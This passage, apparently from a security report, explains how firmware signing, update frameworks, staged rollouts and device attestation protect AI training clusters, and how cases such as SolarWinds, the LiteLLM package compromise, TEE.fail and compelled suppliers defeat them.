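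In both cases OpenAI waited about 30 days before fully revoking the old certificate, because sudden revocation could have blocked its genuine applications. It could wait because Macs by default also require Apple's approval of a new program, and Apple had stopped approving programs signed with that certificate. A BMC usually has no such second check. If its supplier's key leaks, the BMC will keep accepting the key until an update or a change to its fuses removes it.

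### Two keys out of three

A supplier can reduce its dependence on one key by creating several and requiring a minimum number of signatures. Suppose there are three keys, any two of which can approve an update, and a thief steals each with probability p = 0.05 over some period. If the thefts are independent, the thief can sign an update with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

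or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. The first term covers the three ways to steal exactly two keys, and the second covers the theft of all three. The supplier can also lose one key and still sign. If it required all three signatures, a thief would succeed only about 0.01% of the time, but losing any one key would stop all updates.

The calculation assumes that each key is stolen independently, which can easily stop being true. Suppose the supplier stores backups of all three keys in one vault, and a thief has a 2% chance of breaking into it. The total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, and the vault accounts for nearly three-quarters of that.

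| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|
| One key | 5% |
| Two of three, fully separate | 0.7% |
| Two of three, with backups in a shared vault | 2.7% |
| Two of three, with one employee holding two keys | 5% |

In the last row, a thief who bribes or hacks that employee gets both keys, so the rule gives no more protection than a single key. The problem is milder when three employees share the same model of security module, the same login service or the same office. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a supplier gains more from separating its keys properly than from adding a fourth key.

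Separate keys don't help if the people who hold them approve whatever the build server produces. At SolarWinds, three honest signers would have signed the infected program. Each signer therefore needs independent evidence, such as the hash from a separate rebuild.

### Public signing logs

A public signing log is a list of signatures that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from without being noticed. The supplier enters every image it signs, and the operator accepts only images in the log. A thief who signs an image with a stolen key must therefore log it for the operator to accept it, and the supplier can then find an entry it did not make. A log also makes it harder to secretly give one customer a malicious version, which matters if a government can compel the supplier to provide one.

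The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. Proving an entry's place in a log of one million entries takes about 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, because 2²⁰ is roughly one million. Changing or removing an old entry would change the top hash. Independent observers have to compare the top hashes they receive, since a dishonest log operator could otherwise show different lists to different people.

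Logging can reveal a bad signature only after it has been made, and only if someone reads the entries. It would have helped Red Hat find the extra signatures in 2008, but it would have done little for SolarWinds, because the entry would have been for a release SolarWinds had made itself.

### False releases in package registries

Storage is a separate weak point because an attacker who can write to it can bypass the build. The malware from the TanStack packages searched infected machines for credentials and used those credentials to publish more infected packages. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some Mistral AI packages that connect programs to the company's models.

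The malware reached Mistral AI through a developer's device, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The infected JavaScript packages did not work because they referred to a missing file. But a fake version of the Python package, 2.4.6, was available for roughly three hours and collected credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral AI's repository contained no matching source version and no record of a release. A customer who required provenance from the company's usual release process should therefore have been able to reject that version, although the same check would have accepted the TanStack packages.

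Earlier, on March 24, 2026, attackers published two infected versions of LiteLLM, software that many companies use to send requests to AI models. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back five days to a compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system ran the infected scanner, which gave the attackers the credentials to publish new versions.

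The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system that many AI clusters use to assign work to machines (Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026)). LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day, and the registry blocked it after three hours. At the average rate, that is about 425,000 downloads, but many would have been of older, clean versions, so there were probably far fewer victims.

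Neither attack is known to have reached firmware or a BMC. But the TanStack malware searched for SSH keys and for cloud and Kubernetes credentials, which could give an attacker access to the rest of a cluster if stolen from a management server. Operators often do not know which packages they depend on. In Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of workshop participants said their organization had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, though only 18 people responded.

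### The four roles of The Update Framework

An attacker who controls a download server can cause harm without forging a signature. Suppose a compute tray needs compatible BMC and processor packages. The supplier publishes version 1 of both in March and version 2 of both in April. All four files have valid signatures. The attacker could offer version 1 to an operator who already has version 2 (a rollback), keep presenting the March files as the latest (a freeze), or combine version 2 of one package with version 1 of the other (a mix-and-match attack).

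The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design that prevents all three. It came out of the work by Samuel and colleagues and divides the supplier's authority among four roles. TUF's *Roles and metadata* defines what each role signs.

| Role | What it signs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for all roles, and how many must sign | Continued trust in a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of every update file | A false or endlessly large file |
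| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | A mixture of files from different dates |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an early expiry date | Old information presented as new |

The targets role can let another team sign only certain files. In the example, the BMC and processor teams could each have their own list, and the snapshot would show that version 2 of one list belongs with version 2 of the other. The team that makes power-shelf firmware could not approve a file for the accelerators. The operator's software also records the versions it has received and rejects older ones.

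The roles need different levels of protection. The root keys should stay offline, and signing with them should require several people. If thieves steal enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, The Update Framework advises assuming the thieves have already installed malware on the affected machines. The timestamp key has to be online because a program regularly uses it to sign a fresh statement. A thief who has only that key can hide new updates from operators but cannot get a false file installed.

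Expiry dates let the operator detect a freeze. If the timestamp expires after one day and no new one arrives, the operator knows by the next day that something is wrong. An attacker on the network can still block downloads entirely, and TUF ensures only that the operator will notice. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this renewal the most controversial part of the design, because it takes continuous work to counter a fairly narrow threat. Staff at a cluster with no internet connection would have to carry in new timestamps regularly or run their own signed repository inside.

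TUF protects only part of an update's route. Samuel and colleagues assume that the supplier's internal processes are secure, so TUF would have delivered the infected SolarWinds update as a valid update. TUF also protects the server that downloads the files but not the BMC that installs them, so an attacker who sends an old image directly to the BMC faces only the BMC's own check.

### Waiting before a download

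OpenAI's first incident in 2026 happened at the download step. On March 31, attackers published infected versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, through its maintainer's hijacked account. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026)). OpenAI's signing job automatically downloaded one of these versions. OpenAI says this happened because the job used a movable label instead of an exact version's hash and had no minimum age for new packages.

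The value of a minimum age depends on how soon someone else finds the problem.

| Attack | Time from release to discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| TanStack packages | About 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM | About 3 hours |
| XZ Utils | About 5 weeks |
| SolarWinds | About 9 months |

A one-day wait would have avoided the first two but not the others. Waiting would also protect less well against malicious firmware for AI racks, because few outsiders examine that firmware and every operator might be waiting for another to install it first. The operator of a large cluster should therefore run its own tests during the wait.

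### One faulty file on 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, the security company that had analyzed the SolarWinds implant, accidentally caused a worldwide outage. It sent its customers' computers a file of new rules for detecting attacks. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but the program on the computers supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. A flaw in the company's automatic test had let the file through.

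Microsoft estimated that a faulty CrowdStrike rule file crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again at every start and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of CrowdStrike's software, but that setting did not apply to rule files. CrowdStrike has since released them in stages.

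An AI cluster needs the same protection for every kind of change, including settings and temperature limits. Operators use the BMC to repair a host remotely, so an update that disables it also removes their means of fixing the problem, which CrowdStrike's customers mostly did not face. If the supplier permits it, the operator should update the BMC and host firmware on a machine in separate steps. The operator should also keep a tested recovery copy of both.

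In a site with 10,000 compute trays, the operator could update 100 trays first, then 1,000, then the rest. If the new firmware disables every tray, the first stage limits the damage to 1% of them. Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose an update makes each tray crash with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per day:

chance of seeing a crash = 1 − 0.999^(trays × days)

Suppose an update introduces a fault that crashes each tray about once every 1,000 days. A trial on 100 trays has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault within a day and a 50% chance within a week. On all 10,000 trays, the same fault would cause about 10 crashes a day, enough to interrupt a large training run repeatedly. Doubling the number of trays in the trial helps as much as doubling its length. The trial trays should run real work, since some faults appear only under heavy load.

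A trial of an update is much better at finding faults than at finding malicious code. The SolarWinds backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and an attacker could make an implant wait longer.

Staged release also leaves the last machines unprotected for longer, as happened in OpenAI's second incident. After the Axios attack, the company began rolling out new protections to its employees' devices, including a minimum age for packages. The two devices infected in May had not yet received them, and OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. Every staged release therefore needs a deadline for the last machines, and the machines with access to the most valuable secrets should be updated right after the trial.

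### From AMI's patch to the operator

The time during which a known flaw remains open is the sum of several delays:

exposure = supplier's fix + server maker's adaptation + operator's trial + installation

AMI's Redfish login bypass shows how long server makers can take to release a supplier's patch. AMI released its patch on March 11, 2025, but server makers had to build it into their own firmware. GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* gives the dates. HPE released an update for a server used in AI work the same month. Lenovo released its update on April 17, 37 days after AMI's patch, and Asus later released updates for four motherboards. On June 25, 106 days after AMI's patch, CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaw.

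Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Researchers use the same method, and Eclypsium discovered this AMI flaw while examining the company's fix for an earlier one. Once one server maker publishes an update, customers still waiting for theirs from a slower maker are therefore at greater risk than before. Operators can ask for a purchase contract that limits how long the server maker may take to pass on urgent fixes.

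The number of patches is rising too, because researchers report more software flaws each year and now use AI to help find them. Moore's AI-assisted study of BMC firmware produced 123 confirmed findings. If suppliers fix flaws more slowly than researchers report them, the number of known, unpatched flaws grows.

Attackers are also exploiting published flaws sooner. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from publication to first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, though they give no unit for the figure. But attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws. An operator therefore has to work out quickly which few patches are urgent, and can install the rest later.

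### Patching during a training run

Operators often postpone firmware updates until a training run ends, but a planned pause takes up little of the run. If updating the whole cluster takes four hours, that is about 0.3% of a 60-day run, and the job can save its progress just before the pause and continue from there. A faulty update that disables the cluster for a week would take up almost 12%. The risk of a bad update, which a trial reduces, is therefore a stronger reason for caution than the interruption itself.

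An operator can often gain time to test a patch by restricting access to the vulnerable interface. For the AMI flaw, an operator could have blocked Redfish traffic from everywhere except the jump host on the day of the announcement, without changing the firmware. This would not have stopped an attacker who had already reached the jump host, so the patch was still necessary, but it would have made a few days of testing much safer.

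| Flaw | Reasonable response during a run |
|---|---|
| Attackers already use it, and they can reach the device | Block the route at once, test for hours, then pause the run |
| Attackers use it, but the network blocks the route | Test for a few days, then pause the run |
| No known attacks, and it requires a valid login | Update at the next planned pause |
| It affects a feature that is switched off | Keep the feature off and update after the run |

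Spare trays make this easier. The operator can update and test the spares, then move work onto them while it updates the trays they replace. The cluster will run mixed firmware versions for a while, so staff will need a record of which version belongs on which tray. Without it, they could mistake tampering for an unfinished update.

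## How a device proves what firmware it is running

An operator who has updated thousands of trays needs to know what firmware each one is running. A version number is weak evidence because malicious firmware can report a false one. Attestation instead provides a signed report of the device's firmware and settings, which another computer checks before the device is assigned any work.

### Five steps and what each one prevents

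Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes three roles. The attester is the device, the verifier checks its report, and the relying party acts on the result. In an AI cluster, the relying party could be the program that assigns training jobs, or the server that holds the keys to encrypted model weights. The exchange works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
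2. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements, the hashes it recorded at start-up.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then checks a chain of certificates that links the device's key to a manufacturer it trusts.
4. It compares each measurement with a reference value.
5. The relying party applies a policy to the result and gives the machine work or secrets, or refuses.

If the operator leaves out any part of this, an attacker gains an opening.

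| Missing part | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Nonce | Replay a report that the device signed before the infection |
| Certificate check | Sign false measurements with a homemade key |
| Check for revoked certificates | Use a stolen key that the maker has already canceled |
| Reference values | Run malicious firmware, report its true hash and still pass |
| Enforced policy | Fail the check and carry on working |

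In OpenBMC, the program that requests a report supplies the nonce, a 32-byte value. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible nonces, so an attacker cannot collect a signed report for each one in advance. But a verifier that sent the same nonce every time would accept an old report that an attacker had recorded.

The verifier does not need a direct connection to each component. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how a management controller on a DPU collects certificates and signed measurements and passes them on. A compromised controller could withhold the measurements, but it could not alter them without invalidating the signature.

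Attestation requires the chip to hold a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false reports. Secure boot needs no secret inside the device because, as Ruiloba Portilla points out, it only has to keep a public key from being overwritten.

### SPDM carries the report, DICE supplies the identity

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages for steps 1 to 3, so that one verifier can query components from many makers. The industry association DMTF publishes it, with contributors from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Google and Alibaba. It became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF's *SPDM Specification* does not cover step 5 and leaves policy decisions to others, so two clusters with identical hardware can respond to the same mismatch in opposite ways.

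Devices lag behind the standard. Version 1.4, from May 2025, supports post-quantum signatures, but NVIDIA (2025) lists version 1.1, from 2020, for collecting measurements from its network devices, with elliptic-curve signatures. When two devices support different minor versions, they must use the lower one and its smaller set of functions, so upgrading only the verifier does not help. The two may also have no version in common. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, sets 1.2 as its minimum, and a verifier with that setting could not collect measurements from a card that offered only 1.1.

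The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) deals with a different problem. If a device simply kept its private key where its firmware could use it, malicious firmware could sign a report that listed the hashes of clean firmware. DICE makes the key depend on the firmware itself. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2018) specifies how the chip combines a secret unique to the device with a hash of the first code that can change:

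identity value = H(device secret, hash of first changeable code)

The toy hash from the start-up section joins the digits of two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 97. With this hash, a device with secret 58 and a firmware hash of 12 gets the value 89 (the remainder of 5812). If an attacker changes the firmware and its hash becomes 13, the value becomes 90. A device with secret 61 and the original firmware gets 1. Each later layer of code derives its own value from the value of the layer below, and the device generates its signing keys from these values.

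Altered firmware can't obtain the clean version's key as long as the chip hides the device secret before the changeable code runs. But an attacker who exploits a flaw in the genuine firmware gets that version's key. After an update, the device has a new key, and the verifier should stop accepting the old one.

DICE needs only a hardware secret and a small area of fixed code, so makers can build it into cheap controllers that have no TPM. The specifications are still changing, and the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) reached a release candidate for version 1.3 in July.

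### How NVIDIA's accelerators attest

NVIDIA's scheme for its accelerators uses the same ideas. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how it works on an H100, an older model than those in the racks described earlier. This required intercepting messages between the software and the chip, because NVIDIA keeps most of the system closed.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it. At start-up, the accelerator derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. The verifier runs in a confidential virtual machine, where the host's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, as with AMD's SEV.

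The verifier first collects five certificates, two from the accelerator and three from the driver. It replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root. It then asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. After these checks, it requests the report, which has 64 records, each containing the hash of a firmware component or setting. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and of the accelerator's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files for those versions and compares their hashes with those in the report. If all the hashes match, the user can switch the accelerator to a state in which it accepts protected work.

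Because the report determines which reference files the verifier downloads, an old, flawed firmware version could match its own reference file. Operators therefore need to set a minimum version in their policy as well as compare hashes.

NVIDIA runs the revocation and reference-value services, and also offers to do the whole verification remotely. Operators who run their own verifier depend on NVIDIA a little less, but they still get the certificates and reference values from it. A cluster with no internet connection can't reach these services, so its staff would have to bring in reference files and revocation data regularly.

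### Cloudborne and the next customer

In 2018, Eclypsium tested whether one customer's changes to a rented server's firmware would remain for the next customer. Its researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud service and noted its serial number. They changed a single bit in a comment inside the BMC firmware, added a BMC account and returned the server. They rented more servers under a different account until they got the same machine back.

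IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. The BMC's logs and root password had also remained, so a new customer could read traces of the previous customer's activity. Eclypsium named the weakness Cloudborne and published it in February 2019.

The BMC already had the latest available firmware, version 3.72, before the change. Changing one bit in a comment would not alter the version number, so an inventory of versions would have missed it, but a hash of the whole image would have detected the change. According to The Register's *After IBM SoftLayer fails to scrub bare-metal box firmware of any lurking* (2019), IBM began to rewrite the firmware of every BMC before the next customer used the server, including BMCs that reported current firmware, and to erase logs and generate new passwords. IBM found no sign of malicious use and rated the problem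 as low severity. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security products, rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium's rating seems closer to the truth, given how much control a BMC has over its host.

An implant like iLOBleed can fake a firmware rewrite, so the provider should rewrite the firmware through a separate root of trust and then request attestation. IBM's announced remedy covered only BMCs, although Eclypsium warned that a customer could leave an implant in the UEFI firmware, a drive or a network card. For an AI server, the check between tenants should also include every accelerator and DPU.

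### 300 alarms per sweep

Even a very accurate check produces many false alarms in a large cluster. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 servers with 30 attesting components each, and 0.1% of honest components fail the comparison by mistake:

10,000 × 30 × 0.001 = 300 false alarms per sweep

If a sweep raises 300 false alarms and each takes a technician 20 minutes to check, the sweep creates 100 hours of work. An alarm from a device that really has an implant would be one of 301, and tired staff may dismiss it along with the rest.

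A clean server has about a 3% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰) of at least one false mismatch, so isolating every server that raises an alarm would leave roughly 300 clean servers idle after each sweep. A training job on 1,000 servers would lose about 30 of them.

Repeating the check helps only if the errors are random. If they were independent, the chance of two false mismatches in a row would be one in a million, which leaves 0.3 false alarms per sweep. But many mismatches have a lasting cause, so a second check gives the same result. For example, NVIDIA repaired some accelerators of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, by permanently switching off faulty memory channels. This changed their measurements, and driver versions before 550.127.05 did not recognize the change as legitimate, so accelerators that nobody had tampered with could fail attestation until operators installed a newer driver.

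Staff can work much faster if they group alarms by component, version and hash, because 280 of the 300 may have one cause. They should not approve a hash just because it is common, since an attacker who installed the same implant on 280 machines would produce the same pattern. Before adding a hash to the approved list, they need a signed reference value or a maintenance record that explains it. A policy for a training cluster might look like this:

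| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Every component matches a current version | Allow work and release secrets |
| A component matches an old version with a known flaw | Withhold model weights until after the update |
| A hash is unknown | Assign no new work, save the report and investigate |
| A component on the inventory sends no report | Treat it as a mismatch |
| The same unknown hash appears on many machines | Stop any firmware rollout and ask the supplier for a signed reference value |

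The fourth row matters because an attacker who cannot forge a report may simply block it.

Keeping the reference values correct is also a large task. If each of the 10,000 servers has four accelerators with 64 records each, checking the whole fleet once means comparing about 2.6 million hashes for the accelerators alone. If one reference file is missing after an update, thousands of machines can fail the check at the same time. The verifier also needs strong protection, because an attacker who can edit its approved list can make any implant pass.

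### What a matching report leaves open

A correct hash shows that the code is the expected code, not that it is harmless. The infected SolarWinds program would have matched the hash of the official release. Gu and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the host of an H100 in protected mode could see unencrypted details about commands on their way to the accelerator, and could change them, which might let the attacker repeat, reorder or drop commands. The H100's report could be entirely correct despite these weaknesses.

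The supplier often writes the firmware and publishes the reference values, so attestation gives no protection against a dishonest supplier. An operator can take its own reference values from a machine it has tested, but attestation then shows only that the other machines match that one.

The nonce proves that the device just signed the report, but the measurements in it may date from a start-up several weeks ago and miss later changes in memory. When a change does alter a measurement, the time to detect it depends on how often checks run. With one check a day, a change at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. An attacker who knows the schedule could restore the original firmware just before each check, so some checks should come at random times. SPDM 1.4 also defines a notice that a device can send when its measurements change.

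Attestation cannot reveal changes to components that nobody measures. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives an example from Google's cloud. At start-up, a virtual machine receives ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs that the operating system runs. In the BadAML attack, a malicious host uses these programs to read and write the virtual machine's protected memory. Google signs reference values for the start-up firmware but not for the tables, so a customer could receive a correct firmware report even if a table is malicious.

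A report also doesn't show where the device is. An attacker who controls one server could forward the verifier's nonce to a clean machine elsewhere and return that machine's genuine answer. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the answer is fresh. The owner of a cluster can record the identity of every device at installation and reject a report from the wrong device, but a customer who rents a server usually has no such record.

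### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could steal attestation keys. They targeted features such as Intel's TDX and SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which sign attestation reports and let a processor run confidential virtual machines or smaller protected programs.

Makers accepted a weakness in how these features encrypt memory so that they could protect much more of it. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone watching the memory traffic can't read the data directly, but can see when an encrypted value repeats. When a processor signs a report, it looks up table entries that depend on a secret number. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) matched the encrypted values to the table entries, recovered the secret number and used it to calculate the private key. They needed to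 observe only one signature.

To watch the traffic, the team placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000. The attack worked on current DDR5 memory. It also required control of the operating system's kernel, so the threat comes mainly from the server's owner, an insider or a thief, not from a remote hacker. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, so installing every patch would not have protected them.

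TEE.fail extended the team's earlier attack, WireTap, which took keys from SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. A separate team's attack, Battering RAM, used an interposer to change memory addresses, which let it read and write memory that SGX should protect.

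Chuang and colleagues defeated a check that relied on a key in an NVIDIA accelerator, and they did so without extracting the key. They forged the Intel processor's report and combined it with a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. The combination passed the check, although the work ran on an accelerator with no protection. The attack worked because, once the processor's key was stolen, nothing reliably tied the two reports to the same machine.

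The published tests covered Intel and AMD processors, not those NVIDIA designs for its own racks. The method also reads traffic to separate memory modules, so it does not directly threaten a security chip that keeps its key inside. Other physical attacks might threaten such a chip, since Ruiloba Portilla notes that makers do not usually design commercial chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

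### Makers' replies and the follow-up in 2026

Intel and AMD declined to treat the attacks as flaws in their products. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, NVIDIA learned of the research in June 2025, acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. For Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends an integrity-protection mode on its newer server processors and advises customers to check how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

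Intel did revoke a genuine stolen key in November 2025, after the researchers released a bot that signed fake reports with it. Verifiers with the new revocation list should reject the fakes, but those using an old saved copy will keep accepting them. The maker also has to know about a theft to revoke the key, so a key that an attacker extracts and uses quietly stays valid.

Existing processors still have no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. They expect such attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Services that relied on attestation alone have since added checks on where a processor is and who holds it.

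Intel has published a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data center operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, the tools for the scheme had not been released, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. Proof of Cloud, another project, sends people to confirm that a particular provider has a given processor. This is hard to do for thousands of machines, and the automated levels the project plans are not in operation.

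An AI company that owns its cluster can get much of this benefit by keeping a list of the processors it has installed in a guarded building and releasing secrets only to those. It has to remove a processor from the list as soon as the machine leaves for repair or resale. Otherwise, whoever receives the machine could extract the processor's key and use it to request model weights as a trusted member of the cluster.

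## Why it matters who makes and signs the firmware

Most of the checks described so far depend on trusting a supplier, so they offer little protection if the supplier itself sends out harmful code. A government with power over the supplier may be able to make that happen.

### Why a valid signature can mean little

The concern is greatest when the supplier is in an adversarial jurisdiction, a country whose government the buyer regards as hostile and which can compel or infiltrate companies there. The argument has three premises:

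1. A signature shows who approved the code, not what the code does.
2. A government may be able to compel the signer, or place someone inside the company who can get code signed.
3. Updates allow harmful code to arrive after the buyer has inspected the device.

If all three are true, a valid signature from such a supplier gives the buyer little assurance against that government. It still protects the buyer from criminals and from other governments that cannot get code signed.

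The first premise is true of every supplier, friendly or not, but the second depends on the country. In February 2016, a US judge ordered Apple to write a special version of the iPhone's software that would remove the limits on guessing a passcode. The FBI needed Apple's help because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple fought the order in public, and the government dropped the case a month later after someone else unlocked the phone. The case shows that a democratic government may also try to compel a signer. Countries differ in whether the company can refuse, tell its customers and take the matter to an independent court.

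The third premise limits the value of inspecting a device before purchase. One GB200 compute tray has 33 firmware entries. If suppliers updated each one four times a year, the operator would have to examine 132 new images a year for that model alone, mostly without source code.

The main objection is that a supplier caught distributing malicious firmware would lose its foreign customers, so its government has good reason to use this power rarely. But the supplier could send the harmful version to a single customer or disguise it as an ordinary mistake. The missing length checks in BMC firmware were very probably honest mistakes, but deliberate ones would look the same. This risk is a reason to limit trust in a supplier, but it is not evidence that any particular firmware image is harmful.

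### Four routes into the firmware

A government can get control of a device's firmware in four main ways, and the supplier's home country matters more for some than for others.

| Route | What the government needs | Is the code's signature valid? | Does the supplier's country matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled supplier | Power over the company | Yes | Very much |
| Insider | An employee who can change or sign code | Yes | Somewhat, since agents can work abroad |
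| Tampering in transit | Access to the shipment | Usually not | Little; the delivery route matters more |
| Ordinary flaw | Knowledge of the flaw before others can fix it | Yes, because the flaw is in the genuine firmware | Partly, through rules on reporting flaws |

Buying from a friendly country mainly protects against a hostile government forcing the supplier to cooperate, and does much less against an insider. For example, the person behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source project, earned the project's trust over the internet, and nobody has publicly established who that person worked for.

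An attacker who opens a shipment cannot sign firmware, so they need a device that doesn't check signatures, a flaw in the check, or extra hardware. A government that exploits an ordinary flaw doesn't have to tamper with anything, and it can deny any involvement because someone else made the mistake.

### The best-documented cases are Western

The strongest public evidence for three of these routes concerns the United States and its allies, largely because their secret documents have leaked.

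The closest known case to a compelled supplier is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had some of its machines weakened so that the agencies could read customers' messages. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed this in 2020, using an internal CIA history. The machines were much older than signed firmware, but the case shows that buyers can't tell who controls a company from where it is based, even if that is a neutral country.

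The main evidence for tampering in transit is an NSA document from June 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants and sent them on. A photograph shows staff opening a Cisco box. Because this is the agency's own account, it is much stronger evidence than an anonymous claim. The method requires people to handle each machine, so it is better suited to a few devices than to a whole cluster, but a few may be enough because one compromised BMC can attack its neighbors.

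A government can exploit an ordinary flaw in genuine software, as the NSA did with its EternalBlue tool. The agency found a mistake in Microsoft Windows and, according to *The Washington Post*, used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft. Hackers then published the tool, and others built it into the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017.

### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep it secret. It does not mention firmware or signing keys. Chinese officials and lawyers acting for Huawei have argued that the law doesn't oblige companies to install back doors (hidden ways to gain access). The law says that intelligence work must respect the rights of individuals and organizations.

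These limits protect a company only if it can refuse an order and win in court, and outside observers doubt that it could. The law is therefore good evidence that the Chinese government could demand help from a supplier, but not that it has demanded malicious firmware. US law can also compel communications companies to help intelligence agencies in secret, though under court supervision.

Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required suppliers of network products in China to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also bar suppliers from passing the details to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

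The rules have had practical consequences. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, and reported it to its developers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

Early notice of a flaw is especially valuable for firmware, which takes a long time to patch. Lenovo released its update for the AMI login bypass 37 days after AMI's own patch. An agency that learned of a similar flaw two days after its discovery would have at least five weeks to use it. No public evidence shows that China has used a reported BMC flaw in this way.

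### Hidden radios and the Bloomberg story

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters they took apart, and undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Inverters convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into grid power. Reuters relied on two unnamed people and did not identify the makers or say how many devices were affected.

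A hidden radio would bypass the network separation described earlier, because its traffic would never pass through the operator's firewall. Finding one does not prove bad intent, since manufacturers often use one circuit board in several products, and the radio may be left over from a model with remote monitoring. Reuters also reported that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. That incident is better evidence of remote control than the radios are, but it appears to have been a commercial matter.

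The evidence for malicious chips on server boards is weaker. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro motherboards at factories in China. The chips supposedly connected to the BMC and gave access to servers at almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources.

Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to test its motherboards found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published further claims in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. Someone probably would have by now if thousands of boards had carried them, so the specific claims deserve little weight.

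In December 2018, the researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a small device on the wiring between a Supermicro BMC and its flash chip could alter the firmware as the BMC read it. An attacker with access to the board could use this method, but the demonstration was not evidence that anyone had.

### The Gladstone report and the evidence about AI clusters

Harris and Harris (2025) make the broadest public claims about AI data centers. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they warn that Chinese-made parts could bring hidden sabotage tools into American AI data centers. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited a data center with former special forces operators.

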